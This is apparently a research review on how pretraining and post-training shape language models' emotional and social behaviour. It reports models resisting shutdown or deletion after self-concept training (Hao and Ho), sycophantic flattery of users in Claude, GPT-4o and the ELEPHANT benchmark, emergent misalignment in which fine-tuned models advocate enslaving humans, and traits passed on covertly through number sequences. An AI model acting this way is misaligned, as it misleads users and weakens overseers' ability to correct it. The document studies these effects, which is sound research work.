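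Anthropic suggests adding examples of healthy emotional regulation to pretraining text, such as composed empathy and warmth that keeps appropriate boundaries, but leaves testing this to future work. The idea is plausible, given how much Tice and colleagues changed a model's safety choices by adding documents about well-behaved AI.

### Emotion without emotion words

Some studies of how models represent emotion use texts that name the emotion, so their results may only show that a model recognises words like "devastated". For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes without such words. In one, a woman's table is set for two, the coffee has gone cold, and a man's photograph and a small urn are opposite her seat. The scenes covered eight emotions, each in three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, followed a bereavement, a ruined career or the end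 of a relationship. Another 96 passages on the same topics had no emotional content.

Keeman tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. He trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell emotional scenes from neutral ones using only the model's activations. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random emotional scene above a random neutral one, was 1.000 in all six models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probe gave emotional scenes an average score of 0.999 and detailed but unemotional narratives 0.04, so it was probably not just detecting vivid writing.

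Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder when the texts had no emotion words. Scores for these texts were 4.6% to 6.7% lower in the 1-billion-parameter models and 1.1% to 1.9% lower in the larger ones.

Since the base models do so well, post-training is not necessary for a model to represent emotion. It is less clear whether base and instruction-tuned models represent it equally well, because every model scored between 0.999 and 1.000 on texts with emotion words, which leaves almost no room to detect a difference. A probe also shows only that the information is present, so a model could represent grief well and still respond to a widow with nothing but practical information.

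### Four traits during OLMo-3's training

Comparing a base model with a finished one shows only roughly when a representation forms during training. The Allen Institute publishes intermediate versions of its OLMo models, called checkpoints, that allow researchers to estimate this more precisely. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues examined 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

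They studied four traits, which were evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Since base models continue text rather than follow instructions, they described a character called Alex who had the trait or its opposite, and had the model continue the text. In one prompt, Alex finds his neighbour's lost wallet. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not express the intended trait. They then subtracted the average activation for the opposite character from the average for the character with the trait, and used the difference to steer the model.

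The researchers could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model wrote too poorly for the method to work, so the traits may have formed earlier. The "evil" vector reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. The team suggests this is because hostility is common online and easy to imitate, whereas humour takes more skill with language. A second model, Apertus 8B, gave broadly similar results.

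Early vectors still worked on the fully post-trained model, even though the earliest usable ones were more than 70 degrees away from the final vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). That similarity is still far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.016 (1/√4,096). The early vectors seem to represent a rough version of the trait, which pretraining then refines. This fits the persona selection model, since the trait was present before post-training.

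The team also steered OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training. Training on example replies weakened the effect of the "impolite" vector, as one would expect from polite examples. The effects of the "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors weakened only at the next stage, direct preference optimisation, even though preference data can also teach flattery. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made little further difference.

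Moskvoretskii and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They measured how much a fixed push changes the model's replies, not how sycophantic the model is when nobody pushes it. Claude's shift towards brooding also shows that a change in volume can matter a great deal to users.

None of the four traits is an emotion, so representations of love or grief may not form as early. If "loving" formed as late as "humorous", text from late in pretraining could influence it more. Researchers could check when it forms by extracting a "loving" vector from each OLMo-3 checkpoint. They could also repeat this after each stage of post-training, which might show whether example replies or preference data make an assistant more sombre. The Claude study compared only the beginning and end of post-training.

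Knowing when a vector formed during training does not show which documents formed it. By 12 billion tokens, OLMo-3 had trained on millions of pages of many kinds, including quarrels, jokes and condolences. But its training data is public, so researchers could use data attribution to look for documents that may have helped form a "loving" vector. They could then retrain the model without those documents. If the vector formed later or steered replies less, the documents would have helped create it.

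## What deployed assistants do with relationship questions

Outside researchers can retrain OLMo-3 without chosen documents, but they can't do this with ChatGPT or Claude, so they have to compare the assistants' replies and infer the cause from the differences. A flattering reply about somebody's marriage could come from training text in which people comfort each other, from preference data that favored comforting replies, or from the conversation itself, since the model usually has only one side of the story.

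### Requests for guidance on Claude.ai

The most detailed figures on real conversations come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

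A second classifier assessed sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of the guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships therefore accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations, and the average rate for the other subjects was about 7%.

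In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, though it had only the user's account. In others, it helped users interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because they asked it to.

Anthropic attributes Claude's sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback from users. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The company thinks it is harder for a model trained to be helpful and empathetic to stay neutral when a user tells one side of a story and then objects to the response.

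Pushback can explain only a little of the excess, however. The 18% and 9% must describe guidance in general, because no mixture of those two rates gives the 25% for relationships. At those rates, six points more pushback would add only about half a point of sycophancy:

(0.21 − 0.15) × (18 − 9) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

Pushback may have a larger effect when the subject is a relationship. But even if it doubled the rate of sycophancy there too, Claude would still have been sycophantic in about 21% of the relationship conversations that had no pushback. The link between pushback and sycophancy is also partly built into the measure, since a model can fail to keep its position only if somebody challenges it.

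The one-sided account is a better candidate because it is present from the first message. It would also help explain why relationships differ from, say, personal finance, where the other party is often a bank and the user can paste in the figures. Anthropic did not test this, and one-sidedness does not obviously explain the even higher rate for spirituality.

### Retraining on relationship scenarios

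Anthropic used its findings to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It identified ways users push back before Claude gives in, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

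Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation and presented the earlier replies as the model's own, a technique called prefilling. This makes the test harder, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said. For example, if Claude has called a user's boyfriend a narcissist three times in the transcript, a more balanced fourth reply has to contradict the first three.

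Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after pushback. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The new training data may have caused the improvement, but Anthropic says it cannot claim that it did. Many things change between one model and the next, and the company had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios. Sycophancy also fell in the other guidance domains. Anthropic describes this as the training generalising, but an unrelated change that made the model franker about everything could also explain it.

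The choice of test conversations may favour the new models too. Anthropic selected them because earlier versions had gone wrong in them, so any new way that Opus 4.7 flatters people could be missing from the set.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies automatically, and Anthropic checked a small subset by hand. If Sonnet 4.5 also takes the user's side too readily, it may have classed some sycophantic replies as fair, in which case the true rates would be higher than the published ones. This bias would affect comparisons between topics less, unless it is worse for relationships.

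### Posts from a forum on personal conflicts

An outside test can include other companies' models and compare them with people. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's "face" too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding a challenge. "Face" is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others.

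Much of the material comes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The team used 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and 3,027 general requests for advice from earlier studies. For each reply, GPT-4o judged whether it validated the user's feelings or perspective, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. The score for each behaviour is the average difference between the model and people on the same prompts:

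S = (1/n) × Σ [ s_model(p) − s_human(p) ]

Here *n* is the number of prompts, and *s* is 1 if the reply to prompt *p* shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The table gives the rates used to calculate these scores for people and for the average of 11 models.

| Behaviour | Advice requests, people | Advice requests, models | Blamed posters, people | Blamed posters, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
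| Validates the user | 22% | 72% | 7% | 57% |
| Avoids clear guidance | 21% | 84% | 8% | 65% |
| Accepts the framing | 60% | 88% | 47% | 81% |

The human figures for blamed posters are low partly because the team compared the models with top-voted comments on posts the forum had condemned, and such comments seldom validate anybody. The forum is also blunt in general. Even when it found posters not at fault, the human comments validated them only 25% of the time. A friend would probably be gentler, so the gap overstates how far models depart from ordinary kindness.

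Reddit is a common part of pretraining text, but copying this forum's blunt replies can't explain the results, because a model that did so would tell far more people they were wrong. The models could have learned a gentler manner from other text, such as advice columns or condolences, or from post-training. Cheng and colleagues didn't test base models, which would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

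Training text may do more to explain why models are more validating on some subjects than others. In the general advice requests, both people and models were most validating about romantic relationships, which fits the high rate of sycophancy Anthropic found on that subject. Models may have learned from human writing to offer more comfort when someone asks about a boyfriend than when they ask about a career.

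### Both sides of the same quarrel

A model may also excuse a poster because its moral standards differ from Reddit's. To separate this from sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. In one post, a man turns off location sharing with his jealous girlfriend. In the rewrite, the girlfriend asks whether she was wrong to want it on. The models had to judge each writer either at fault or not at fault, and on average they judged both writers not at fault in 48% of pairs.

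The models behaved quite differently from one another, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 cleared both sides in 22% of pairs and agreed with the forum about both in 73%. Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared both in only 15%, but it blamed both in 27%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cleared both in 15%, but in 51% of pairs it failed at least once to give one of the permitted answers. Among the pairs it answered properly, it cleared both sides in about 31%.

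Clearing both sides is not always inconsistent, because some conflicts are nobody's fault. The forum has a verdict for these, but the test didn't allow it. GPT-4o also had to supply the wrongdoer's reasons when it rewrote a post, which may have made that person sound more reasonable than in the original. Someone who read only the new version might well forgive them. The 48% is therefore best read as a measure of how much the verdict depends on who tells the story, which reflects the conversation as well as the model.

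*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives different figures for the benchmark because it covers eight models and uses different measures for some behaviours. A follow-up by Cheng (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions "50% more" than people did, which appears to mean percentage points. The Decoder's article on the version published in *Science* in 2026 gives a human rate of 39% and model rates 38 to 55 points higher. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, reports less siding with both parties in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

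### What preference data rewards

If post-training makes models more validating, preference data is an obvious possible cause. Cheng and colleagues applied their measures to pairs of replies in public preference datasets. They used pairs responding to about 1,400 personal questions from three datasets, and a sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, which has separate sections for training models to be helpful and to be harmless.

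| Data | Behaviour | Preferred replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | Validates | 38% | 33% |
| | Avoids clear guidance | 58% | 54% |
| | Accepts the framing | 18% | 19% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | Validates | 4% | 4% |
| | Avoids clear guidance | 45% | 51% |
| | Accepts the framing | 79% | 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | Validates | 6% | 4% |
| | Avoids clear guidance | 49% | 31% |
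| | Accepts the framing | 31% | 49% |

The team concludes that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. The differences for personal questions are in that direction but small, and the two halves of HH-RLHF give conflicting results on framing and guidance. The large difference in framing in the helpful half may have arisen because raters preferred answers over evasions, rather than because they preferred flattery. Any reply that simply answers a question tends to accept its framing.

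A small difference in the data can still have a large effect. Suppose the preferred reply to a personal question validates the user 38% of the time and the rejected reply 33% of the time, independently of each other. Only the preferred reply then validates in 0.38 × 0.67 = 25.5% of pairs, and only the rejected reply in 0.62 × 0.33 = 20.5%. When only one reply validates, it is preferred about 55% of the time. A preference model that learned only this would score a validating reply higher by the logarithm of those odds, ln(25.5/20.5) ≈ 0.22.

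Reinforcement learning on these scores usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard theory, if β is the strength of that penalty, training that runs to completion changes the odds of a validating reply as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.22/β)

A model that starts out validating 33% of the time would reach 38% if β is 1, and about 82% if β is 0.1. Real preference models learn many other things at once, so these figures are not predictions, but they show that the amount of validation depends on how hard the developer trains as well as on what raters prefer.

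The same team also ran an experiment that provides better causal evidence. They built about 2,900 preference pairs in which the preferred reply validated the user only if people had done so, and trained Llama 3 8B on them with direct preference optimisation. Before training, the model validated users asking for general advice 59 points more often than people did. After training, it validated them 12 points less often than people did on held-out questions. Training on a similar set of pairs about framing had almost no effect on how often the model accepted the user's framing.

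Preference data can change a model's tone quite easily, since a model can offer less comfort by dropping a few stock phrases. It seems harder to teach a model when to question a premise, such as a user's belief that a friend is avoiding them, because that requires identifying what the user has left out.

Some models were more sycophantic towards posters who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than towards those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and human comments showed the same pattern. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may have picked this up from Reddit text in pretraining. But the two groups may also have been writing about different kinds of behaviour. Swapping the partner's gender in each post would test this.

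### The same model in an app

Most researchers send questions through an API, a connection meant for programmers. Ordinary users type into an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave ELEPHANT's forum posts to four newer models through both routes. They used 1,000 posts by people the forum had blamed and 1,000 two-sided pairs. The table gives the share of sycophantic results, pooled across all four behaviours.

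| Model | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

If the company runs the same model in both places, the pretraining text, preference data and user's message should be the same on both sides of each row. The difference then most likely comes from what the company adds to the app, such as a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), or from how it routes messages between models. Anthropic, for instance, says its Claude.ai system prompt includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care.

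Klem and Peters suggest that instructions to be warm may be responsible, which would fit the earlier finding that prompting a model to be warm makes it agree more. They couldn't see the instructions, so they don't claim to have identified the cause. Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because they asked the apps each question three times in fresh conversations and nearly all the comparisons came out the same way.

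DeepSeek differs from the other assistants. It cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of pairs through the API but in only 43% in the app. Klem and Peters wonder whether this difference reflects a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That seems doubtful, because the same Chinese company offers both versions. An instruction or setting that exists only in the app would explain the difference more simply.

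These results also affect how to read the other tests. Figures obtained through an API may understate what most people see, and a researcher who attributes an app's manner to training data could be mistaken about the cause.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

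OpenAI blames the reward signals, the scores that reinforcement learning tries to raise. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

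An invented example shows how adding a training signal can make a model more flattering without anyone wanting that. A user plans to send an ex a twelve-page letter tonight. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while an encouraging reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the frank reply. If user ratings count for 30% of the total and the main signal for 70%, the frank reply gets 0.65 and the encouraging one 0.69, so training favours encouragement instead.

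This case is stronger evidence about causes than most, because the same product changed within days and changed back when OpenAI restored the old version. New pretraining text is unlikely to explain such a sudden shift, but it can't be ruled out entirely, because OpenAI lists "fresher data" and better use of memory among the changes and says each may have played a part. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

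The update also increased a tendency that was already there. Cheng and colleagues found that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the new ratings, validated 83% of the posters whom the forum had blamed.

Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial result is a problem for any developer who relies on users' ratings, because the people judging the update were also the ones being flattered.

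### Users who say they are attached

The tests so far mostly concern a user's relationships with other people. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested what models do when the relationship is with the assistant. They read 53 detailed Reddit posts by people who described ChatGPT or a similar system as a companion, and identified recurring behaviours, such as naming the assistant, preferring it to people or calling it a romantic partner. Three language models then wrote 368 messages covering 31 of these behaviours.

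The team sent each message once to Gemma 3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply low, medium or high on two kinds of traits. Some encourage companionship: agreeing excessively, talking as if the model were human, trying to keep the user talking, and presenting the model as better than people. Others set boundaries, for example by referring the user to friends or professionals, mentioning the limits of a computer program, or declining to play a human role.

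All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma 3 most and Phi-4 least. Replies that presented the model as better than people were the rarest kind. When one message thanked the assistant for being the only one who truly understood the user, Gemma answered that this "really brightens my day (in a manner of speaking!)", while Claude said it was glad and gently encouraged the user to look after their human relationships.

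Claude was the most likely of the models to resist a human role when users spoke of love or friendship. When users mentioned grief, loneliness or mental health problems, however, it set as few boundaries as Gemma did, while o3-mini set more. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken just when users are most vulnerable, a conclusion that fits Claude better than o3-mini.

They also say that these behaviours "emerge naturally" from instruction tuning, the training on example requests and replies. They didn't test a base model, so this is a guess, and at least one base model, Claude Sonnet 4.5's, already tended to give empathetic replies before post-training. The users' messages may also explain some of the warmth, since almost any polite answer to "I love talking to you" will sound somewhat companionable. Comparing the models' replies with replies written by people, such as counsellors,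 would show how much of the warmth is excessive.

One judge and one reply per message provide limited evidence, especially as longer replies scored higher on all the traits. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the ratings with three judge models, and all three disagreed with one another in only about 1.6% of cases, compared with 22% for random ratings on a three-point scale. The judges evidently agree to some extent, though they may share the same mistakes.

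### Bing's declaration of love

The best-known case of an assistant speaking of love is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an OpenAI model. Roose (2023) reported in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a column for The New York Times, that the chatbot had declared its love for him. The conversation lasted about two hours (Mollman, 2023). Near the end, Roose asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot helped, then returned to the subject of love and wrote "I just want to love you and be loved by you" (reprinted in Friendly Letter's *A Columnist Meets An AI Chatbot Stalker*).

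That much is on record, but the explanations were guesses. Roose wondered whether the model had drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. The writer Dan Sinker, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that a long chat becomes a hall of mirrors in which the bot reflects the user back.

Sinker's explanation fits part of the exchange. By the time Roose asked about rakes, the conversation already contained the chatbot's declarations of love, and a model that predicts the next token would tend to continue in the same way, much as Claude did with the prefilled conversations. It is a weaker explanation of why the subject was love, unless Roose had brought it up. Science fiction, romance novels or fan fiction in the training data could explain that. Neither company published a trace of the reply to its training data, and nobody outside the companies could check what the model was trained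 on.

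## When the training text does not explain the reply

The claim that Bing's chatbot learned to declare its love from science fiction could mean several things. The training data may have contained scenes like the conversation with Roose. Chatbots in that data may have declared their love so often that another declaration was the most likely continuation. Or the data may have contained no closely similar scene, and the model produced something that the data only implied about lonely machines. Different evidence would refute each of these explanations.

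| Explanation | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | The data contains text like the reply | A search of all the data, by meaning as well as wording, finds nothing like it |
| Frequency | The model gives the reply about as often as the data would suggest for that context | The two rates differ, or changing the rate in the data leaves the replies unchanged |
| Inference | The reply follows from something the data implies but does not state | Text that implies something else changes the replies in the same way |

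Resemblance explains the least, because a corpus of trillions of tokens contains something like almost any sentence about love. Frequency is more useful because it makes a numerical prediction, but it applies mainly to base models, since developers use post-training to make assistants kinder than the average forum reply. Inference is the most interesting of the three and the hardest to test, because someone has to say what the data implies before seeing what the model does.

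### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on code with security holes. According to Vetter and colleagues, the model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four open models. They trained each one on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the replies were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. After the models were trained on good answers about the same subjects, the rate was never above 0.4%.

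The fine-tuning data contained no speeches about ruling the world, so neither resemblance to that data nor its frequencies can explain the change. The pretraining data may explain it, since it is full of villains. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training strengthened internal features for sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for empathetic language and for responding to a crisis. When they strengthened a single feature in a copy of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned only on good answers, 62% of its replies were misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features in the other three models almost never had this effect. The model could evidently produce villainous replies before anyone trained it on bad advice.

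The best evidence for inference comes from experiments that change the request but keep the reply the same. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes experiments in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Training on the same code then no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. The replies are identical, so the difference must come from the request, and code that somebody asked for doesn't imply malice. But the result could have a simpler explanation, because asking for insecure code makes it more probable before training begins, which leaves training less to change.

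Another of their examples is harder to explain that way. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, as it did between 1876 and 1889. The training answers didn't mention states, but somebody who used those bird names would probably have lived around that time.

### A trait passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues describe a harder case, subliminal learning, in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They took a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences came to like owls too, though the numbers had nothing to do with birds. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

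A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both start at zero. The model's tendency to write certain numbers is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*.

1. The developer makes the teacher like owls by raising *b* to 1. This also raises its number score to 1.
2. The student starts at zero and learns only to match the teacher's number score. Both parameters affect that score equally, so training raises them equally and stops when each is 0.5.
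3. The student's liking for owls is now 0.5, although no training example involved an owl.

In a different model, the liking for owls is *b* − *a*. This model learns the same numbers and ends with the same two values, so its owl score is zero.

The same thing holds more generally for a small training step. Let *d* be the change that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a table of how much each parameter affects the numbers. If the student starts from the same parameters and the penalty is the squared difference between its numbers and the teacher's, its first step is

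s = η Jᵀ J d, so that s · d = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

where η is the size of the step. The student can't move away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards it whenever that change affected the numbers at all.

A model with a different starting point can train on the same numbers without developing the student model's preference for owls, so the student did not infer that preference from the numbers in the ordinary sense. The training data caused the preference only in combination with the student's own parameters. Even a thorough audit of the numbers would find no sign of the preference. In principle, a developer who trained an assistant on a related model's answers about spreadsheets could also pass on the way that model consoles people.

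### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) filtered their training data to exclude the behaviour they were looking for. They trained five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to when a language model uses it. In one version, "I" meant the model's weights (its trained parameters). In others, it meant the running process with its current conversation, the family of related models, the model's goal, or its preferences.

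Each version had 1,200 questions and answers. The answers defined what counted as the same self and when that self would end. For the weights version, the definition was "You end when that tensor no longer exists anywhere" (a tensor is a table of numbers). Claude Opus 5 checked that no answer stated or implied a preference, desire, intention, action or value judgement.

Hao and Ho then presented models with a proposal to permanently end one of these five things and leave the others alone. The table shows how much more often a model rejected the proposal when it concerned the thing the model had learned to call "I".

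| "I" refers to | Rise in rejections |
|---|---|
| The weights | 45 points |
| The running process | 52 points |
| The model family | 27 points |
| The goal | 8 points |
| The preferences | 24 points |

When the proposal concerned one of the other four things, rejections fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the models did not simply become more protective of everything. In another test, each model chose three of five attributes to carry over to a new copy and ranked them. Across both tests, 72 of 75 comparisons moved in the direction the definitions implied.

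The models also applied the definitions to copies of themselves. Those trained to identify with their weights approved being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 74% of the time, but approved an unrelated replacement only 18% of the time. The untrained models approved these replacements 47% and 58% of the time, respectively.

Hao and Ho conclude that the effects cannot come from "the training data itself". That is true of their 1,200 answers, but not of the other text the models were trained on. Human writing nearly always treats a person's own end as something to avoid. If a model is also taught when "you" end, resisting that event follows. So this is a good example of inference, with one premise from fine-tuning and the other probably from pretraining. Researchers could teach the models the same definitions about another AI system, then ask what that system would do. This would help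 show whether the models were applying a general idea about how anyone reacts to ending.

The study used one random seed and a small set of extra parameters. The models only picked from listed options, and none tried to prevent a deletion. But the results could matter for people attached to an assistant. If a user asks whether next month's version will still be "you", the answer may depend on a definition that nobody thought of as emotional training.

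### Two copies of Claude in conversation

In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, when talking to each other with little instruction, tended to discuss consciousness, thank each other profusely, and drift towards spiritual themes. The company called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a pattern that conversations tend to end up in. According to a passage reprinted by Nautilus, it "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors".

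"Without intentional training" only means that nobody aimed for this result. Developers don't aim for sycophancy either, and training can still produce it.

The training text can explain the wording, since the web has plenty of gratitude and mysticism. How often these themes appeared is harder to explain, because very few human conversations end in thanks, emojis and descriptions of silence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that Claude has a slight tendency towards such subjects, too small to notice in an ordinary reply, which grows when the model keeps responding to its own output.

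Even a very small lean can be enough. Suppose the chance of a spiritual reply starts at 2%, and each turn multiplies the odds by *k*. After *n* turns,

odds = (0.02 / 0.98) × kⁿ

| Multiplier per turn | After 7 turns | After 30 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 4% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 7% | 83% |

These numbers are invented, but real conversations of different lengths did differ in this way. In one set of conversations that lasted only about seven turns, the models discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically ended before the spiritual talk or the silence.

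On this account, the training data explains at most the slight lean, and the repeated exchange explains where the conversation ends up. Pairing Claude with a person, or with a model that leans towards football, would test this. If the account is right, the drift should weaken or change direction.

It is unclear how common the drift was. A forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, says it happened in about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude 4. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests of seven Claude models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. It lists consciousness as the most common topic for Opus 4, in about 35% of conversations. The two figures may measure different things, since a conversation can end in bliss without being mainly about consciousness.

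Later models behaved differently. Haiku 4.5 mostly talked about the conversation itself, and the most common topic for Opus 4.6 was "performativity". These models presumably learned from much of the same web text, so post-training probably explains the differences. But pretraining data also changes between versions, and newer data may include articles about the 2025 finding.

### Can a model learn social reasoning from text?

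In all of these cases, a model did something its training text didn't show. A data-based explanation can also predict what a model will fail to do. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) argued in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that the kind of text models learn from limits how well they can learn to reason about other people.

They gave three reasons besides reporting bias. Books, articles and encyclopedias show which words a writer used, but not which ones the writer rejected or why. If you ask where Taylor lives and somebody answers "Somewhere in the U.S.", you can guess that they don't know or don't want to tell you, because you know what else they could have said. Such text also rarely shows how the reader reacted, whereas somebody talking to a friend can see when a remark has hurt. Most of it also follows one main character, so it describes other people's thoughts less often.

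Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on Social IQa, a test of everyday social reasoning, and it scored 55%, more than 30 points below people. They also gave it stories in which somebody moves an object while another character is out of the room. GPT-3 correctly answered 90% to 100% of the questions about where the object was, but at most 60% of those about where a character thought it was, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, so Sap and colleagues doubted that size alone would close the gap.

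The broad prediction has not held up well. Sap and colleagues themselves cite a score of 73% on Social IQa for PaLM, another model trained to predict text. In 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six newer models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies of those tests.

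One possible objection is that the models had seen the tests. Suppose a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions, always gets those right, and answers the rest as well as the average person. Its score would be

0.81 = m + (1 − m) × 0.56, which gives m ≈ 0.57

The model would need to have memorised about 57% of the questions. That seems a lot, but a model could also benefit from reading textbooks that explain how psychologists score such questions. Changing one detail in each question so that a different answer becomes correct would help separate reasoning from recall. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions, and people found them about as difficult as the originals, which is some evidence against pure recall.

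The tests may also measure different abilities. Emotional-intelligence tests are mostly about what somebody feels or how best to respond, while the stories about moved objects require keeping track of who knows what. A model could accurately describe how people react to betrayal and still write as if the husband in a user's story had already found out, when he hasn't.

The newer models also learned from preference data, which supplies some of the rejected alternatives and reactions that Sap and colleagues said were missing from static text. They had suggested combining text with human feedback. High scores from finished assistants therefore don't show that text alone was enough. PaLM's score is better evidence that it was, though some of its lead over GPT-3 could come from differences in how researchers prompted the two models.

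Because of the focus on one main character, models should be worse at reasoning about everybody else. This prediction is narrower and more relevant to advice about relationships. GPT-3 was 5 to 15 points worse on questions about other people in a situation. After reading that Aubrey had babysat Tracey's children to earn extra money, it predicted that Tracey, rather than Aubrey, would want to save up for a vacation. Current models may well no longer make this mistake. If they do, it would affect nearly every conversation in which somebody describes a partner who isn't there.

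### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer the strongest defence of data-based explanations. In their persona selection model, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They acknowledge that the idea predates their article.

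On this view, a reply doesn't have to resemble anything in the data or follow its frequencies. It has to be what the selected character would say. To predict the effect of training on an answer *y* to a message *x*, they ask "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" and expect the Assistant to become more like that. Bayes' rule expresses the same idea:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

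Suppose a model treats the Assistant as one of three kinds of adviser. A careful one gives harmful medical advice 1% of the time, a careless one 40% and a malicious one 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| After one harmful answer | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| After two | 1% | 37% | 62% |
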